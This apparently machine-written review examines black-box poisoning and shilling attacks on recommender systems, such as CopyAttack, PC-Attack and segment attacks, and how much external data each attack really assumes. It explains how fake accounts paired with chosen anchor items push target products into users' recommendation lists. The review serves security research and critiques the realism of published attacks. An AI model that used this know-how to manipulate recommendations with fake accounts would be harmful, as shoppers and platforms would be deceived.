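# Black-box attacks on recommender systems that rely on external knowledge, and how realistic their assumptions are

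## How fake accounts change recommendations

A recommender system picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming site or the products in an online shop. Most recommenders use what people have clicked, bought, watched or rated to predict what each person will want. This leaves them open to abuse, because anyone who can register an account can add to this data. A seller with a new product, for example, has an obvious reason to register a few dozen accounts and have them all "buy" it.

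Researchers have studied attacks that use fake accounts since the early 2000s, under the names shilling, profile injection and data poisoning. Much of the recent work assumes a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see the recommender's code or settings. But many of these attackers are assumed to have other information, such as user histories from another site or facts about the items. Whether a real attacker could get this information despite privacy settings and closed data is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what the attacker needs it for.

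### The interaction table

*Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Deshpande and Karypis, 2003) sets out a standard form of this table. Each row is a customer, each column is an item, and a cell holds a 1 if that customer has bought that item and a 0 if not. A row is one person's user history (many papers write "user profile"), and a column shows everyone who has bought the item. Services that collect star ratings put the number of stars in the cells instead, with 0 for "not rated".

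Nearly all of the table of users and items is blank. MovieLens 100K, a public set of film ratings popular with researchers, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so about 94% of its cells are empty. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) also used a set of Amazon video ratings that is 99.91% empty. The recommender predicts which blanks will be filled next. For each user, it scores the items the user does not have yet, sorts them by score, and shows the best k, perhaps 10 or 20, as the top-k list.

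Collaborative filtering means doing this from the table alone, without any idea of what the items are. It relies on co-occurrence: if many of the people who have one item also have another, the two probably belong together. Deshpande and Karypis measure this with the cosine between two columns, which for a table of 0s and 1s comes down to

similarity of X and Y = (users of both) / √(users of X × users of Y)

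The result lies between 0 and 1. Without the denominator, a best-seller would look similar to everything because so many people own it. To build a list for one user, the system looks up the items most similar to each item in the user's history, removes those the user already has, adds up the similarities for each remaining candidate and sorts by the total.

Newer systems rarely count pairs explicitly. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studies matrix factorization, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. The system fits these so that multiplying a user's numbers with an item's reproduces the known cells, then uses the same multiplication to fill in the blanks. Items with overlapping users still tend to have similar numbers, so co-occurrence still strongly affects the recommendations.

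### A small worked attack

Suppose items A and B have four users each, and two people have both. The similarity of A and B is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5. The attacker wants to sell item T, whose only user so far does not have A. The similarity of A and T is 0, so owning A does not make anyone more likely to be recommended T.

The attacker opens two accounts and gives each the history {A, T} or, with less luck, {Z, T}, where Z is an unrelated item.

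| | Users of A | Users of T | Users of A and T | A–T similarity | A–B similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After two profiles {A, T} | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2/√18 = 0.47 | 2/√24 = 0.41 |
| After two profiles {Z, T} | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the two fake accounts each own {A, T}, T overtakes B in the recommendations for fans of A. The accounts link T to A and weaken the link between A and B, since A now has two users who do not own B. With {Z, T}, the attacker uses the same number of accounts, but fans of A see no change. T may be recommended to people who own Z, which is little use if the likely buyers are not among them.

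The attack is easy in this example because the items have so few users. If A and B have 400 users each, with 200 in common, their similarity is still 0.5, but two fake profiles bring the similarity between A and T to only about 0.06. The attacker needs 101 fake profiles to push T past B. Choosing a more popular A reaches more people but requires more fake accounts. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes recommenders that list an item only if it also passes a popularity threshold, which a T with three users might not meet.

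### Promotion, demotion and the parts of a fake profile

The attack on T's behalf is a promotion attack, or "push" attack. B's fall was a side effect, but it could equally have been the aim. A demotion attack, or "nuke" attack, tries to keep the target item off people's lists. If the table holds star ratings, the attacker can do this directly by rating the target low. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) simulated this by having every fake account give a 1 to the best-rated film with at least 50 ratings. A table of 0s and 1s can't record a vote against an item, so the attacker has to promote other items until the target drops off the list. For this reason, Fang and colleagues treat demotion as a special case of promotion, and they test only promotion, as does much of the field. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024)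 distinguishes both types from attacks with no target item, in which a competitor wants to make all of the platform's recommendations worse.

A fake profile is the history of an account that the attacker controls. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) divides a profile in the customary way. The target item is the one whose recommendations the attacker wants to change. The attacker chooses the selected items deliberately and uses the same ones in every fake profile. Filler items, usually a few chosen at random for each account, make the history look like a real person's. All other items in the catalogue stay unrated. In the profile {A, T}, A is a selected item and there is no filler, which would make the two accounts rather easy to spot.

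Usage is loose, though. Fang and colleagues call everything except the target "filler", including items that the attacker has chosen with great care.

Early methods for building fake profiles followed simple rules. In a random attack, the fake accounts rate random filler items, with scores drawn from the distribution of all ratings on the site. An average attack also uses random fillers but rates each one near that item's own average. A bandwagon attack adds some popular items to try to reach the many users who like them. Even these simple methods require some information, such as the items' average ratings for an average attack.

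### Measuring success

The usual measure of an attack's effect is the hit ratio, HR@k, which is the share of tested users whose top k recommendations contain the target item. If the target item appears in the top-10 lists of 13 out of 1,000 real users, HR@10 is 0.013, or 1.3%. When there are several target items, experimenters average the ratio over them. The hit ratio doesn't measure the item's position in the list or whether anyone clicks on it.

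Fang and colleagues report that fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users raised the hit ratio of unpopular Amazon videos about 580 times, from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0576. That is a change from almost no users to about one in seventeen. The effect is still substantial, but the multiple is so high in large part because the starting ratio was so low.

The same experiments test how much it matters which other items a fake account rates. Fang and colleagues used optimisation to choose the ten items each fake account would rate alongside the target, and compared this with the older random, average and bandwagon attacks. On MovieLens, with fake accounts equal to 3% of real users and an unpopular film as the target, all three older attacks left HR@10 at 0, while the optimised profiles raised it to 0.0104. The comparison with the average attack is especially clean because that attack gives the target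 the same top score and draws the other scores in the same way, so only the choice of items differs.

The gap was much smaller on the far sparser Amazon dataset, where the average attack scored 0.1358 and the optimised one 0.1727. Fang and colleagues guess that a fake user can more easily resemble many real ones when data is sparse. Choosing the right filler items therefore seems to matter most when real users have left plenty of data, and random fillers may work fairly well on a service with little use.

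### What the attacker can see

The optimised profiles in that comparison came from a white-box attack, in which the attacker knew the recommendation algorithm and its settings and had the table of ratings. Few people think a real attack would look like this. Li and colleagues also assume an attacker with full knowledge, and defend the assumption as a worst case, on the old security principle that one should assume the enemy knows the system.

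A grey-box attacker knows part of this. In the grey-box test of Fang and colleagues, the attacker knows the algorithm but not its one adjustable setting. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's architecture, parameters or training code. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes this attacker as someone who can only supply inputs and read the resulting recommendations, "with or without some auxiliary data". Papers differ on what that data includes. In the black-box test of Fang and colleagues, the attacker plans for one kind of algorithm and the target runs another, but the attacker can still use the ratings to plan. Under other papers' definitions, a black-box attacker cannot see the training data.

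In its review of the field, *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) identifies two broad approaches for an attacker without access to the model. The attacker can train a surrogate model, a recommender that stands in for the hidden one, and design the fake profiles against it. Alternatively, the attacker can query the target and learn from what it recommends.

### Frozen models and retrained ones

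The A, B and T example assumes that the system has recalculated its similarities after the fake accounts were added. Item-based systems do this in a separate model-building phase. Until the next one, the stored similarities don't change, and the fake accounts have no effect on anyone else's list. An experiment is a retraining test if it adds the fake profiles, retrains the recommender on the enlarged table and then measures the hit ratio. Papers call an attack tested this way a poisoning attack.

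Wang and colleagues write the attacker's task as a problem with two levels:

choose the fake data F that makes the attack on model M(F) most successful,
where M(F) is the model that best fits the real data and F together

The second line makes the problem difficult because every change to F changes the model. In principle, the attacker has to train a whole recommender to find out what one more fake account would do. Fang and colleagues show that the exact problem is intractable for their graph-based recommender, so they approximate it by adding fake users one at a time.

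Fake accounts can change some recommenders' output before the model is retrained. A graph neural network computes an item's numbers from the users and items linked to it, and learns in training how to combine those neighbours. If fake accounts link T to A, T has new neighbours, and its numbers can change at once even though the learned weights stay the same. An experiment that injects profiles into such a model and records the new lists without retraining is a frozen-model test, which researchers call an evasion attack. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022) ran one on PinSage, a recommender built on a graph neural network, in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*.

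Several black-box attacks learn by trial and error, so they need prompt feedback. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the attacker sets up probe accounts ("pretend users") in advance, injects a profile, and checks what share of the probe accounts are now shown the target item. The attacker uses this share, the hit ratio, to choose the next profile. This works well if recommendations change soon after each injection. If a service adds new accounts to its model only at the next training run, the attacker would see no change until then. A good result on a frozen model that responds to new accounts without retraining is therefore weak evidence about a service that waits for retraining.

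### Finding item A

Profiles like {Z, T} waste the attacker's accounts whichever test the experimenters use, so the attack depends heavily on knowing which item serves as A. This item has several names in the literature; Yang and colleagues call it the anchor item. Their key challenge is to choose the anchors and decide how many fake visits to give each one.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs the target item in fake profiles with a "trigger item" that is easier to promote to the intended audience, so that promoting the trigger also promotes the target. To choose the trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate model, tries one small step of promotion on each candidate, and keeps the item that gains most. In a retraining test on Amazon book data, ten fake accounts raised the target's HR@20 from 0 to 1.14%, while an earlier attack without a trigger item left it at 0. The effect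 is small in absolute terms. All the hit ratios reported for that dataset are multiples of 0.0952%, which would fit about 1,050 tested users, of whom 1.14% would be twelve.

Still, ten accounts is very few, as earlier work had generally needed fake accounts above 1% of the user base. The attacker in this experiment also used data from half of the dataset's users to choose the trigger item. Mao and colleagues consider this assumption practical because companies such as Amazon have released parts of their data, but they warn that the fake profiles may work less well if the attacker has only data from an unrelated platform.

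An attacker with no such records has to learn about A from another source. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to promote the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The cast, producers and genre are public, and they suggest the first film in the series as a likely A. This guesses users' behaviour from facts about the items, and it will work better for film series than for products such as phone chargers. External knowledge is information that does not come from the recommender's responses to the attacker's own accounts. It includes facts of this kind and user histories, whether from another platform or from the target itself.

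## What counts as external knowledge, and what the label "black-box" leaves out

Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, use "external knowledge" for something most black-box attackers have. Their examples are data from a different domain, item metadata and some of the target's real users. They don't define the phrase, but none of these examples comes from the target's responses to the attacker's own accounts. The term must also be limited to information about users, items or their interactions that the attacker uses to design the attack, so that it excludes knowledge of the model.

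Suppose a novelist wants a bookshop to recommend her children's fantasy novel to Harry Potter fans. Knowing what else those fans read is external knowledge, while knowing whether the shop's algorithm compares items or users is knowledge of the model. If she opens an account, buys a Harry Potter book and looks at the shop's suggestions, she is getting answers from the target. Her control depends on how many accounts she can open and keep open.

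An attack can need a lot of one of these kinds of knowledge and none of another. *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness* describes a common division of attacks into "low-knowledge" and "informed", where an informed attacker knows both the model and the distribution of the data. An attacker who has every customer's history but doesn't know which algorithm the shop runs fits neither group, yet much of the literature on black-box attacks is about this kind of attacker.

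The main kinds of external knowledge are user histories from elsewhere, item metadata, real user histories from the target, and summary statistics such as an item's popularity or average rating. They differ greatly in size. For MovieLens 100K, the overall average rating is one number, the average ratings for individual films are 1,682 numbers, and the full table of users and films has almost 1.6 million cells. Metadata can't be compared this way because it contains nothing about what anyone watched.

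### What the early attacks had to know

Researchers treated the need for knowledge as a burden on the attacker from the start. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) assumes an attacker who cannot see the ratings table but can get broad statistics about it. The random attack requires the average and spread of all ratings, which an outsider could estimate from a small sample. The average attack requires each film's average rating. MovieLens showed these averages to its users, and the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) published its own.

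The experiment used about a million ratings from 7,463 MovieLens users, with 22 films as targets. Lam and Riedl counted how many target films appeared in a user's top 40. They tested two recommenders. On the user-based one, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, 50 fake accounts using the average attack raised this count by 1,674%. The random attack needed 100 accounts to do about as well (1,649%), so knowing the films' averages roughly halved the number of accounts needed. The extra knowledge didn't help in the same way on the item-based recommender. With 100 accounts, the random attack raised the count by 229% and the average attack by only 117%, even though the average attack moved the predicted ratings more.

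*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) separates "knowledge cost", the effort of gathering information about the system or its users, from "execution cost", the effort of entering the fake profiles. The attack with the highest knowledge cost copies whole profiles from the target system's database and adds the target item. The bandwagon attack has a low knowledge cost because it relies on best-sellers, which anyone can identify without access to the shop's data. It worked about as well as the average attack against user-based recommenders, but neither had much effect on item-based ones.

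To attack an item-based recommender, an attacker needs to know what particular people like in order to choose which items to pair with the target. Mobasher and colleagues consider this impractical for individuals but quite feasible for a group, and call an attack aimed at a group a segment attack. They chose horror fans as the group and took five films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*) from popular lists on IMDb and another film site. The fake profiles gave top ratings to films from this set and to the target film.

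Among users who had rated at least three of the five films highly, the segment attack worked better than the average attack, which needs far more data. A few titles from a website were more useful than a long list of averages because they showed which items belong together. The test helped the attacker a little, since the researchers kept only combinations of three films that at least 50 users in the dataset liked. An outsider couldn't check this, though films this famous would probably meet the condition.

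O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed with little knowledge of the domain. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) reported that both user-based and item-based recommenders were highly vulnerable to specific attacks that need little such knowledge. Many later attacks, including many labelled "black-box", need far more data than these older ones.

### Why black-box attackers get the full table

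Hiding the model can make data more valuable to the attacker. An attacker who knows the algorithm and its parameters can work out directly how a fake profile would change the recommendations. Without that knowledge, the attacker may train a surrogate model, which requires data. In most experiments, that data is the target's own interaction table.

Other attackers use the interaction table to imitate real users. AUSH, the method in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, needs real profiles because it uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake profiles and another tries to tell them from real ones. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, list AUSH as a black-box attack, although they point out that it must be retrained on the clean interaction table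 for every new target item. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Attack*, label what appears to be the same method white-box. Both labels are defensible, since Nguyen, Pham and colleagues go by access to the model, while Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also take the use of historical data into account.

Recent papers still use "black-box" in the looser sense. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a "realistic black-box setting" in which the attacker sees part of the interaction data. In research on membership inference, where the attacker tries to find out whether a person's data was used for training, a black-box attacker may know the distribution of the training data and users' past interactions, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025).

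Attackers are sometimes given the full table for convenience, because experimenters already need it to train the target. Nguyen and colleagues, whose attack uses language-model agents to run the fake accounts, say the attacker learns only from lists shown to those accounts, but their algorithm takes the clean table as an input. It may be there only to run the simulation. In other work full access is a deliberate worst case. Li and colleagues use it this way and admit that it "seems extreme". Assuming the worst case is a sensible way to test a defence, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could carry out the attack.

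### The comparison by Zeng and colleagues

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, set out what 13 earlier attacks and their own PC-Attack require. In condensed form, their comparison looks like this:

| Attacks | Data from the target | Knowledge of the model | Surrogate model | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA, SGLD | Full table | Architecture and parameters | No | No |
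| TrialAttack | Full table | Architecture | Yes | No |
| RevAdv, RAPU, Leg-UP, LOKI | Full table | None | Yes | No |
| DCGAN, AUSH, RecUP | Full table | None | No | No |
| PoisonRec, CopyAttack | e × n × k | None | No | Yes |
| Model extraction | c × k | Architecture | No | Yes |
| PC-Attack | A share p of the table | None | No | No |

Here n is the number of items, k is the length of a recommendation list, e is the number of rounds of training, and c is the number of queries. Ten of the 13 earlier attacks use the full table, and seven of those ten need no knowledge of the model. PC-Attack learns general patterns from another platform's data and by default also uses up to 10% of the target platform's data. It also needs the numbers of users and items, and a list of users who have interacted with the target item.

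The data column mixes external knowledge with answers from the target. The full table records what other people did, while e × n × k and c × k count recommendations that the attacker reads. CopyAttack, by Fan and colleagues, also needs user histories from another platform. The data column omits these histories, and the original comparison instead lists the ability to attack across domains as an advantage of CopyAttack. There is no column for item metadata.

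A few of Zeng and colleagues' entries are doubtful. They mark model extraction as working without a surrogate, but describe it in the text as a way of bringing a surrogate closer to the target. They also list RAPU as having the full table, but elsewhere mention it as an attack on incomplete data.

PoisonRec is harder to classify. Zhang and Chen explain that it learns from how often the platform recommends the target item to all users, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object that outsiders can rarely find this out. An attacker can't get that total from the lists shown to a few accounts. The total is a summary statistic from inside the platform, so it counts as external knowledge.

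The experiments by Zeng and colleagues also give some idea of what the full table is worth. They gave each attack 50 fake profiles and tried it on seven recommenders and three datasets. RevAdv, which had the full table, got the target item into fewer top-50 lists than the simple random attack in 16 of the 21 comparisons. It could also do far better: on one matrix-factorization recommender, with Amazon car products, it reached 92% of users and the random attack 31%. (The scores for AUSH and the segment attack are identical in all 21 comparisons. That looks like a copying error, so it's best to ignore both.)

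These datasets are small, with 780 to 2,928 users, so 50 fake profiles equal roughly 2% to 6% of the user base. With so many fakes, careful planning may matter less than it would on a large platform. An attack that had access to the full table may not have needed it to succeed.

### Hard cases

A best-seller list is external knowledge even when the target platform publishes it, because it summarises other people's purchases and the attacker can read it without an account. In *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can see which products a shop advertises as most bought, but has no popularity figures for the rest of the catalogue and no real user histories. The attacker estimates the popularity of other items by querying the recommender and counting how often each one comes up. Popularity can therefore be external knowledge or information obtained by querying the target,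 depending on how the attacker learned it.

Knowing even one popular item can help an attacker a lot. Zhang, Duan and colleagues added fake histories, equal to 1% of the training data, to the training set of a recommender that generates the next item's code piece by piece. On Amazon industrial products, the attack raised the target's top-10 hit ratio by 0.1 percentage points when random items came before the target, and by 43.3 points when a popular item came directly before it. On short videos, the same change increased the gain from 1.3 to 9.8 points. These figures cover only test histories that end with that popular item, so the 43.3-point gain doesn't apply to all customers.

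An old research dataset from the same platform is a more serious advantage because it contains real user histories from the target, even if age has made them less useful. Mao and colleagues gave their attacker half of a dataset to imitate an outdated copy. This is a reasonable test of missing data, but both halves come from the same period, so their users will have much the same tastes and know the same products. A dataset from several years ago won't contain a product launched last month, which may be the one the attacker wants to sell.

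An attacker who uses a language model trained on public reviews may not hold any dataset. The model can still suggest which films horror fans like, and this counts as external knowledge because it didn't come from the target's answers. It combines item metadata with imprecise information about what people buy and enjoy. Nguyen and colleagues call their attack "training-free", which is true for the attacker only because somebody else has already trained the language model. It is also hard to tell how much such an attacker knows. If the model's training text included the reviews or ratings used in an experiment, the attacker may already have some of that data through the model.

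Recommendations shown to anyone are the hardest to classify. An Amazon product page may list what customers who viewed the item also viewed, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collect such lists by starting at a random item, recording its neighbours, moving to one of them and repeating. On sites that recommend only from a user's own history, they have fake accounts rate random items and record the recommendations that follow. Those recommendations are clearly responses to the attacker's own accounts. It makes sense to treat the public lists the same way, because the attacker is reading the recommender's current output, as any visitor could, and learns about other customers only through it. Lists that somebody else collected and published years ago, however, would be external knowledge.

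These boundaries make it possible to compare what the main families of attack need. All of them also need accounts. The entries list what each attack used when its designers tested it, and it may work with less.

| Attack family | External knowledge | Knowledge of the model | Answers from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average and spread of all ratings | None | None |
| Average | Average rating of each item used | None | None |
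| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers; overall rating statistics | None | None |
| Segment | A few items that one group likes | None | None |
| White-box optimisation (Li and colleagues) | Full interaction table | Algorithm and parameters | None |
| Most surrogate and profile-generating attacks, such as RevAdv and AUSH | All or much of the interaction table | Usually none | None |
| Trigger item (Mao and colleagues) | Part of the interaction table | None | None |
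| Copied histories (Fan and colleagues) | Histories from another platform with some of the same items | None | Repeated lists for probe accounts |
| Cross-system transfer (Zeng and colleagues) | Another platform's data, up to 10% of the target's, user and item counts, some users of the target item | None | None |
| Knowledge graph (Chen and colleagues) | Item metadata | None | Repeated lists for probe accounts |
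| Language-model agents (Nguyen and colleagues) | What the language model has learned; typical ratings of items | None | Repeated lists for fake accounts |
| Popular item plus queries (Zhang, Duan and colleagues) | Item catalogue and a best-seller | None | Many lists for chosen histories |
| Model extraction | Little beyond the item catalogue | Sometimes the type of recommender | Many lists for made-up histories |

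## User histories taken from another platform

An attacker who can't see the target platform's interaction table may be able to get one from another platform, the source. Netflix, for example, once released the ratings of about 480,000 customers for a public competition, and other services carry many of the same films. CopyAttack copies real users' histories from the source into fake accounts on the target, which works only if the two platforms share many items. PC-Attack instead learns general patterns in how users and items are linked, then applies them to a target that may have no items in common with the source.

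### Copying real histories

In the small example with items A, B and T, the attacker's main problem was to find A, the item whose fans might also want T. Someone on another platform who already has T has probably also chosen items that go well with it. An attacker who copies that person's history gets those items too, without having to work out which of them is A. Fan and colleagues also expected copied histories to be harder to detect than invented ones, because they record what a real person did.

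The attacker still has to decide whom to copy. CopyAttack chooses users by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a score and makes high-scoring actions more likely. The Netflix data used in the experiments has 478,471 users, and a program choosing among that many separate actions would learn very slowly. Fan and colleagues therefore arrange the users in a tree. They run matrix factorization on the source data to give each user a short list of numbers, split the users into equal-sized groups whose members have similar numbers, and keep splitting until each branch ends in one user. A small neural network at each fork gives the probability of taking each branch.

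A tree six levels deep with nine branches at each fork has 9⁶ = 531,441 leaves, enough for all 478,471 users. The program then makes six choices among nine options instead of one choice among all the users. On the Netflix data, the method took about three hours to produce a result with the tree, and had produced none after 48 hours without it.

Most users in the tree are useless for a given target item because they have never watched it. Before the search starts, a mask blocks every branch that leads only to such users, so the program can choose only users who have watched the item.

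A second network then decides how much of the chosen history to keep, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and clips it around the target item. If someone watched ten films and the target came fifth, keeping half leaves the third to the seventh. Fan and colleagues prefer this to picking items at random because films watched at about the same time are more likely to be related, and because the clipped history keeps a real person's viewing order.

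The attacker injects the clipped history as a fake profile. After every three injections, the program checks the hit ratio among 50 probe accounts and uses it as the reward for both kinds of network. A run with 30 profiles therefore requires ten checks, or 500 recommendation lists. It also requires 80 accounts, 30 to influence recommendations and 50 to measure the effect. The probe accounts need histories too, because a personalised recommender has little information about a user without them, but Fan and colleagues don't say what those histories contain.

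They also don't say how many practice runs the program had before the scored run. A tree of the size described above has about 66,000 forks before masking, and one run of 30 profiles passes through at most 180 of them. In a simulation, the experimenter can delete the fake accounts and start again as often as necessary. On a live platform, every practice run would need its own accounts, so an attack could require many more than 30 profiles.

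### How well the copies worked

The experiments used two pairs of film datasets. In the first, the target was MovieLens 10M and the source was Flixster, a film-rating site. In the second, the target was MovieLens 20M and the source was Netflix. Fan and colleagues kept only five-star ratings and dropped source films that the target lacked. They trained the target recommender, PinSage, once and then froze it. They chose 50 target films with fewer than ten interactions each and allowed the attacker 30 profiles (0.16% of the users in the first pair and 0.08% in the second).

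*Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added a third pair, with the book site Book-Crossing as the target and Amazon's book data as the source, and introduced an improved version, CopyAttack+. The table gives HR@20 for each method.

| How the attacker makes the profiles | MovieLens, from Flixster | MovieLens, from Netflix | Book-Crossing, from Amazon |
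|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.178 |
| Copies random users | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.186 |
| Copies random users who have the target item, keeping 70% of each history | 0.177 | 0.101 | 0.224 |
| CopyAttack without clipping | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.274 |
| CopyAttack | 0.260 | 0.270 | 0.293 |
| CopyAttack+ | 0.292 | 0.284 | 0.329 |
| Invents profiles by trial and error, with no source data | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

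Copying the histories of randomly chosen users has almost no effect. In the Flixster test, much of the gain comes from copying users who have the target item, which requires no machine learning. The learned choice of users matters more with Netflix, where copying random users who have the target item raises the hit ratio only to 0.101. An attacker who invents profiles without any source data achieves a higher ratio. Histories from another platform are therefore better than none only if the attacker selects and trims them well.

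These hit ratios also mean less than they appear to. Ranking every film for every user would have taken too long, so Fan and colleagues ranked the test film against 100 randomly sampled films that the user had not interacted with. A film placed at random there would make the top 20 about 20% of the time. If they scored the attacks this way, as seems likely, CopyAttack moved obscure films from far below average in the recommender's ranking to about where a random ordering would put them, or a little higher. A film ranked about 1,400th in the catalogue of 6,984 has a roughly even chance of making the top 20 in this test, but it would not appear in a real list of 20. Some target films may have reached real top-20 lists, but the averages can't show whether any did.

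The sampling may also have made the attacker's task easier. If the probe accounts' lists came from similar samples, the program could receive a reward as a film climbed from 5,000th place to 1,500th. A real platform shows only its actual top 20, so the reward would stay at zero throughout that climb and the program would have nothing to learn from.

### Long histories

Even after clipping, the profiles that CopyAttack injected averaged 695 films in the Flixster test and 255 in the Netflix test, while an average user of either target system had about 22. People who have seen a very obscure film have often seen many others. Flixster users who had a target film averaged 1,350 films, compared with 46 for users copied at random.

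The attack therefore uses few accounts but adds a fairly large amount of data. In the Flixster test, 30 profiles of 695 films each add nearly 21,000 interactions, or almost 5% of what the target already had. Each fake account gives five stars to about a tenth of the catalogue. Such a history was real on Flixster, but it could still stand out on a platform where most people have rated a couple of dozen films. Neither paper tests whether a detector would flag such accounts.

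The length of CopyAttack's profiles also complicates the comparison with random copying, because the random profiles were much shorter as well as less relevant. The comparison is more even in the book test, where CopyAttack's profiles averaged 11 books, about twice as many as a normal Book-Crossing user had. The hit ratio rose from 0.178 to 0.293, compared with 0.186 for random copying, a much smaller improvement than the sevenfold increase in the Flixster test. Clipping also mattered less with books, presumably because there is little to remove from an 11-book history.

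### Practising on a surrogate

CopyAttack+ lets the attacker practise on a surrogate model, which Fan and colleagues train on the source platform's data and attack in the same way as the target. The attacker can see every user's recommendations in the surrogate, so no probe accounts are needed there. The copied person is already in the source data, so adding an exact duplicate may be of little use for training. Before each practice injection, the attacker therefore adds or removes about 1% of the items at random.

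In the better of two versions, which is the one in the table, the program learns from both systems at once:

total reward = hit ratio among the target's probe accounts + λ × hit ratio among the surrogate's users

λ sets how much weight the surrogate gets. The improvement over CopyAttack is modest, at 0.014 to 0.036 depending on the pair of datasets. Fan and colleagues also ran a retraining test on the Flixster pair against NeuMF, which combines matrix factorization with a neural network, and the new version again performed best. However, they consider attacks that depend on retraining infeasible for an outsider who doesn't know when the platform updates its model.

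They also split the target's items into ten groups by popularity and attacked 50 items from each. The attack worked best on items in the most popular 30%, probably because these were already close to the top of many recommendation lists. This makes it less useful to a seller whose product is little known.

Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, object that CopyAttack does nothing to make its fake profiles differ from one another. Their attack chooses users by contrastive learning, which here trains a model to give similar numbers to users who have the same target item and different numbers to users who don't. The attacker then groups users by these numbers and widens the pool of candidates to include people who lack the target item but resemble those who have it. A reinforcement-learning program chooses from this pool and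 can add items, remove items or change ratings.

The program trained for 1.5 million steps on 15 simulated recommenders, which the experimenters reset every 4,000 steps. Nobody could do that on a live platform, so a good surrogate is a major advantage if learning takes anywhere near this long. It's less clear how much feedback the attacker needs from the target, because the abstract describes learning from the surrogate alone, while the last phase of the method also uses the target's recommendations to adjust the attack.

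Agate and colleagues tested it on MovieLens 32M with Netflix as the source, using only films found in both datasets and interactions up to the end of 2005. With fake profiles equal to 3% of the user base, the hit ratio on NeuMF was about 0.25, compared with 0.095 for linking the target to popular films and 0.02 for copying random profiles. These comparisons are useful, but they don't include CopyAttack, and 3% is about 20 times the share of fake accounts in the Flixster test, so the results can't show whether the newer method is better. Agate and colleagues leave detection to future work, even though realistic profiles are one of their main aims.

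### Transferring patterns without shared items

PC-Attack doesn't need a shared catalogue because it ignores what the items are. An interaction table can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each user and item and a line joining each user to the items they have interacted with. Graphs from different platforms have some features in common, such as usually having a few items with very many users and many items with only a few. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could learn such patterns from restaurant reviews on Yelp and use them against a car-parts shop.

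They train an encoder, a neural network that turns the surroundings of a dot into a list of numbers. The encoder receives two descriptions of each dot. The first is a small piece of the graph, collected by a random walk that returns to the starting dot with a probability of 0.8 at each step. The second is a sequence that lists the dot's direct neighbours and then the neighbours of those neighbours. If the dot is an item, the sequence lists its users first and then the other items those users have, which keeps the two groups separate.

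Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar numbers to the two views of one node and different numbers to views of different nodes. This training uses no names or categories, so the trained encoder can process a graph from any platform.

PC-Attack still needs a graph of the target platform, so the attacker has to collect some data there. The collection starts from a popular item, moves to users who have it in their histories and then to other items in those histories, and stops at 10% of the target's data. Zeng and colleagues consider this practical partly because, they say, an outsider can look up the buyers of a popular Amazon product. PC-Attack also needs the platform's total numbers of users and items because it creates a vector for each one. The vectors for users and items outside the collected data start out random.

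PC-Attack next simulates a successful attack by adjusting the numbers until the target item looks similar to every other item and its users look similar to all other users. This step requires a list of the target item's users. Using the adjusted numbers, PC-Attack draws 50 users, favouring those who appear most interested in the target item, and looks for items they have in common. These become the selected items in a fake profile, and ten popular items serve as filler. The attacker repeats the draw for each profile and injects the profiles without reading any recommendations.

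PC-Attack can draw users from the unseen 90%, but the attacker doesn't have their histories, so can't know which items they share. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would deal with this. The problem might never come up in a simulation, because the full table is on the same computer.

### Where PC-Attack wins and loses

Zeng and colleagues trained PC-Attack on Yelp for their 21 comparisons. The three targets were the small film-rating dataset FilmTrust, Amazon's car products, and Amazon's tools and home-improvement products.

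PC-Attack had the highest hit ratio of the eight attacks in eight of the 21 comparisons, which is respectable given that it was limited to 10% of the target's data and several of the other attacks had the full table. Its results against the random attack are less impressive, because that attack needs hardly any data. PC-Attack beat it in all seven comparisons on FilmTrust, four of seven on car products and two of seven on tools.

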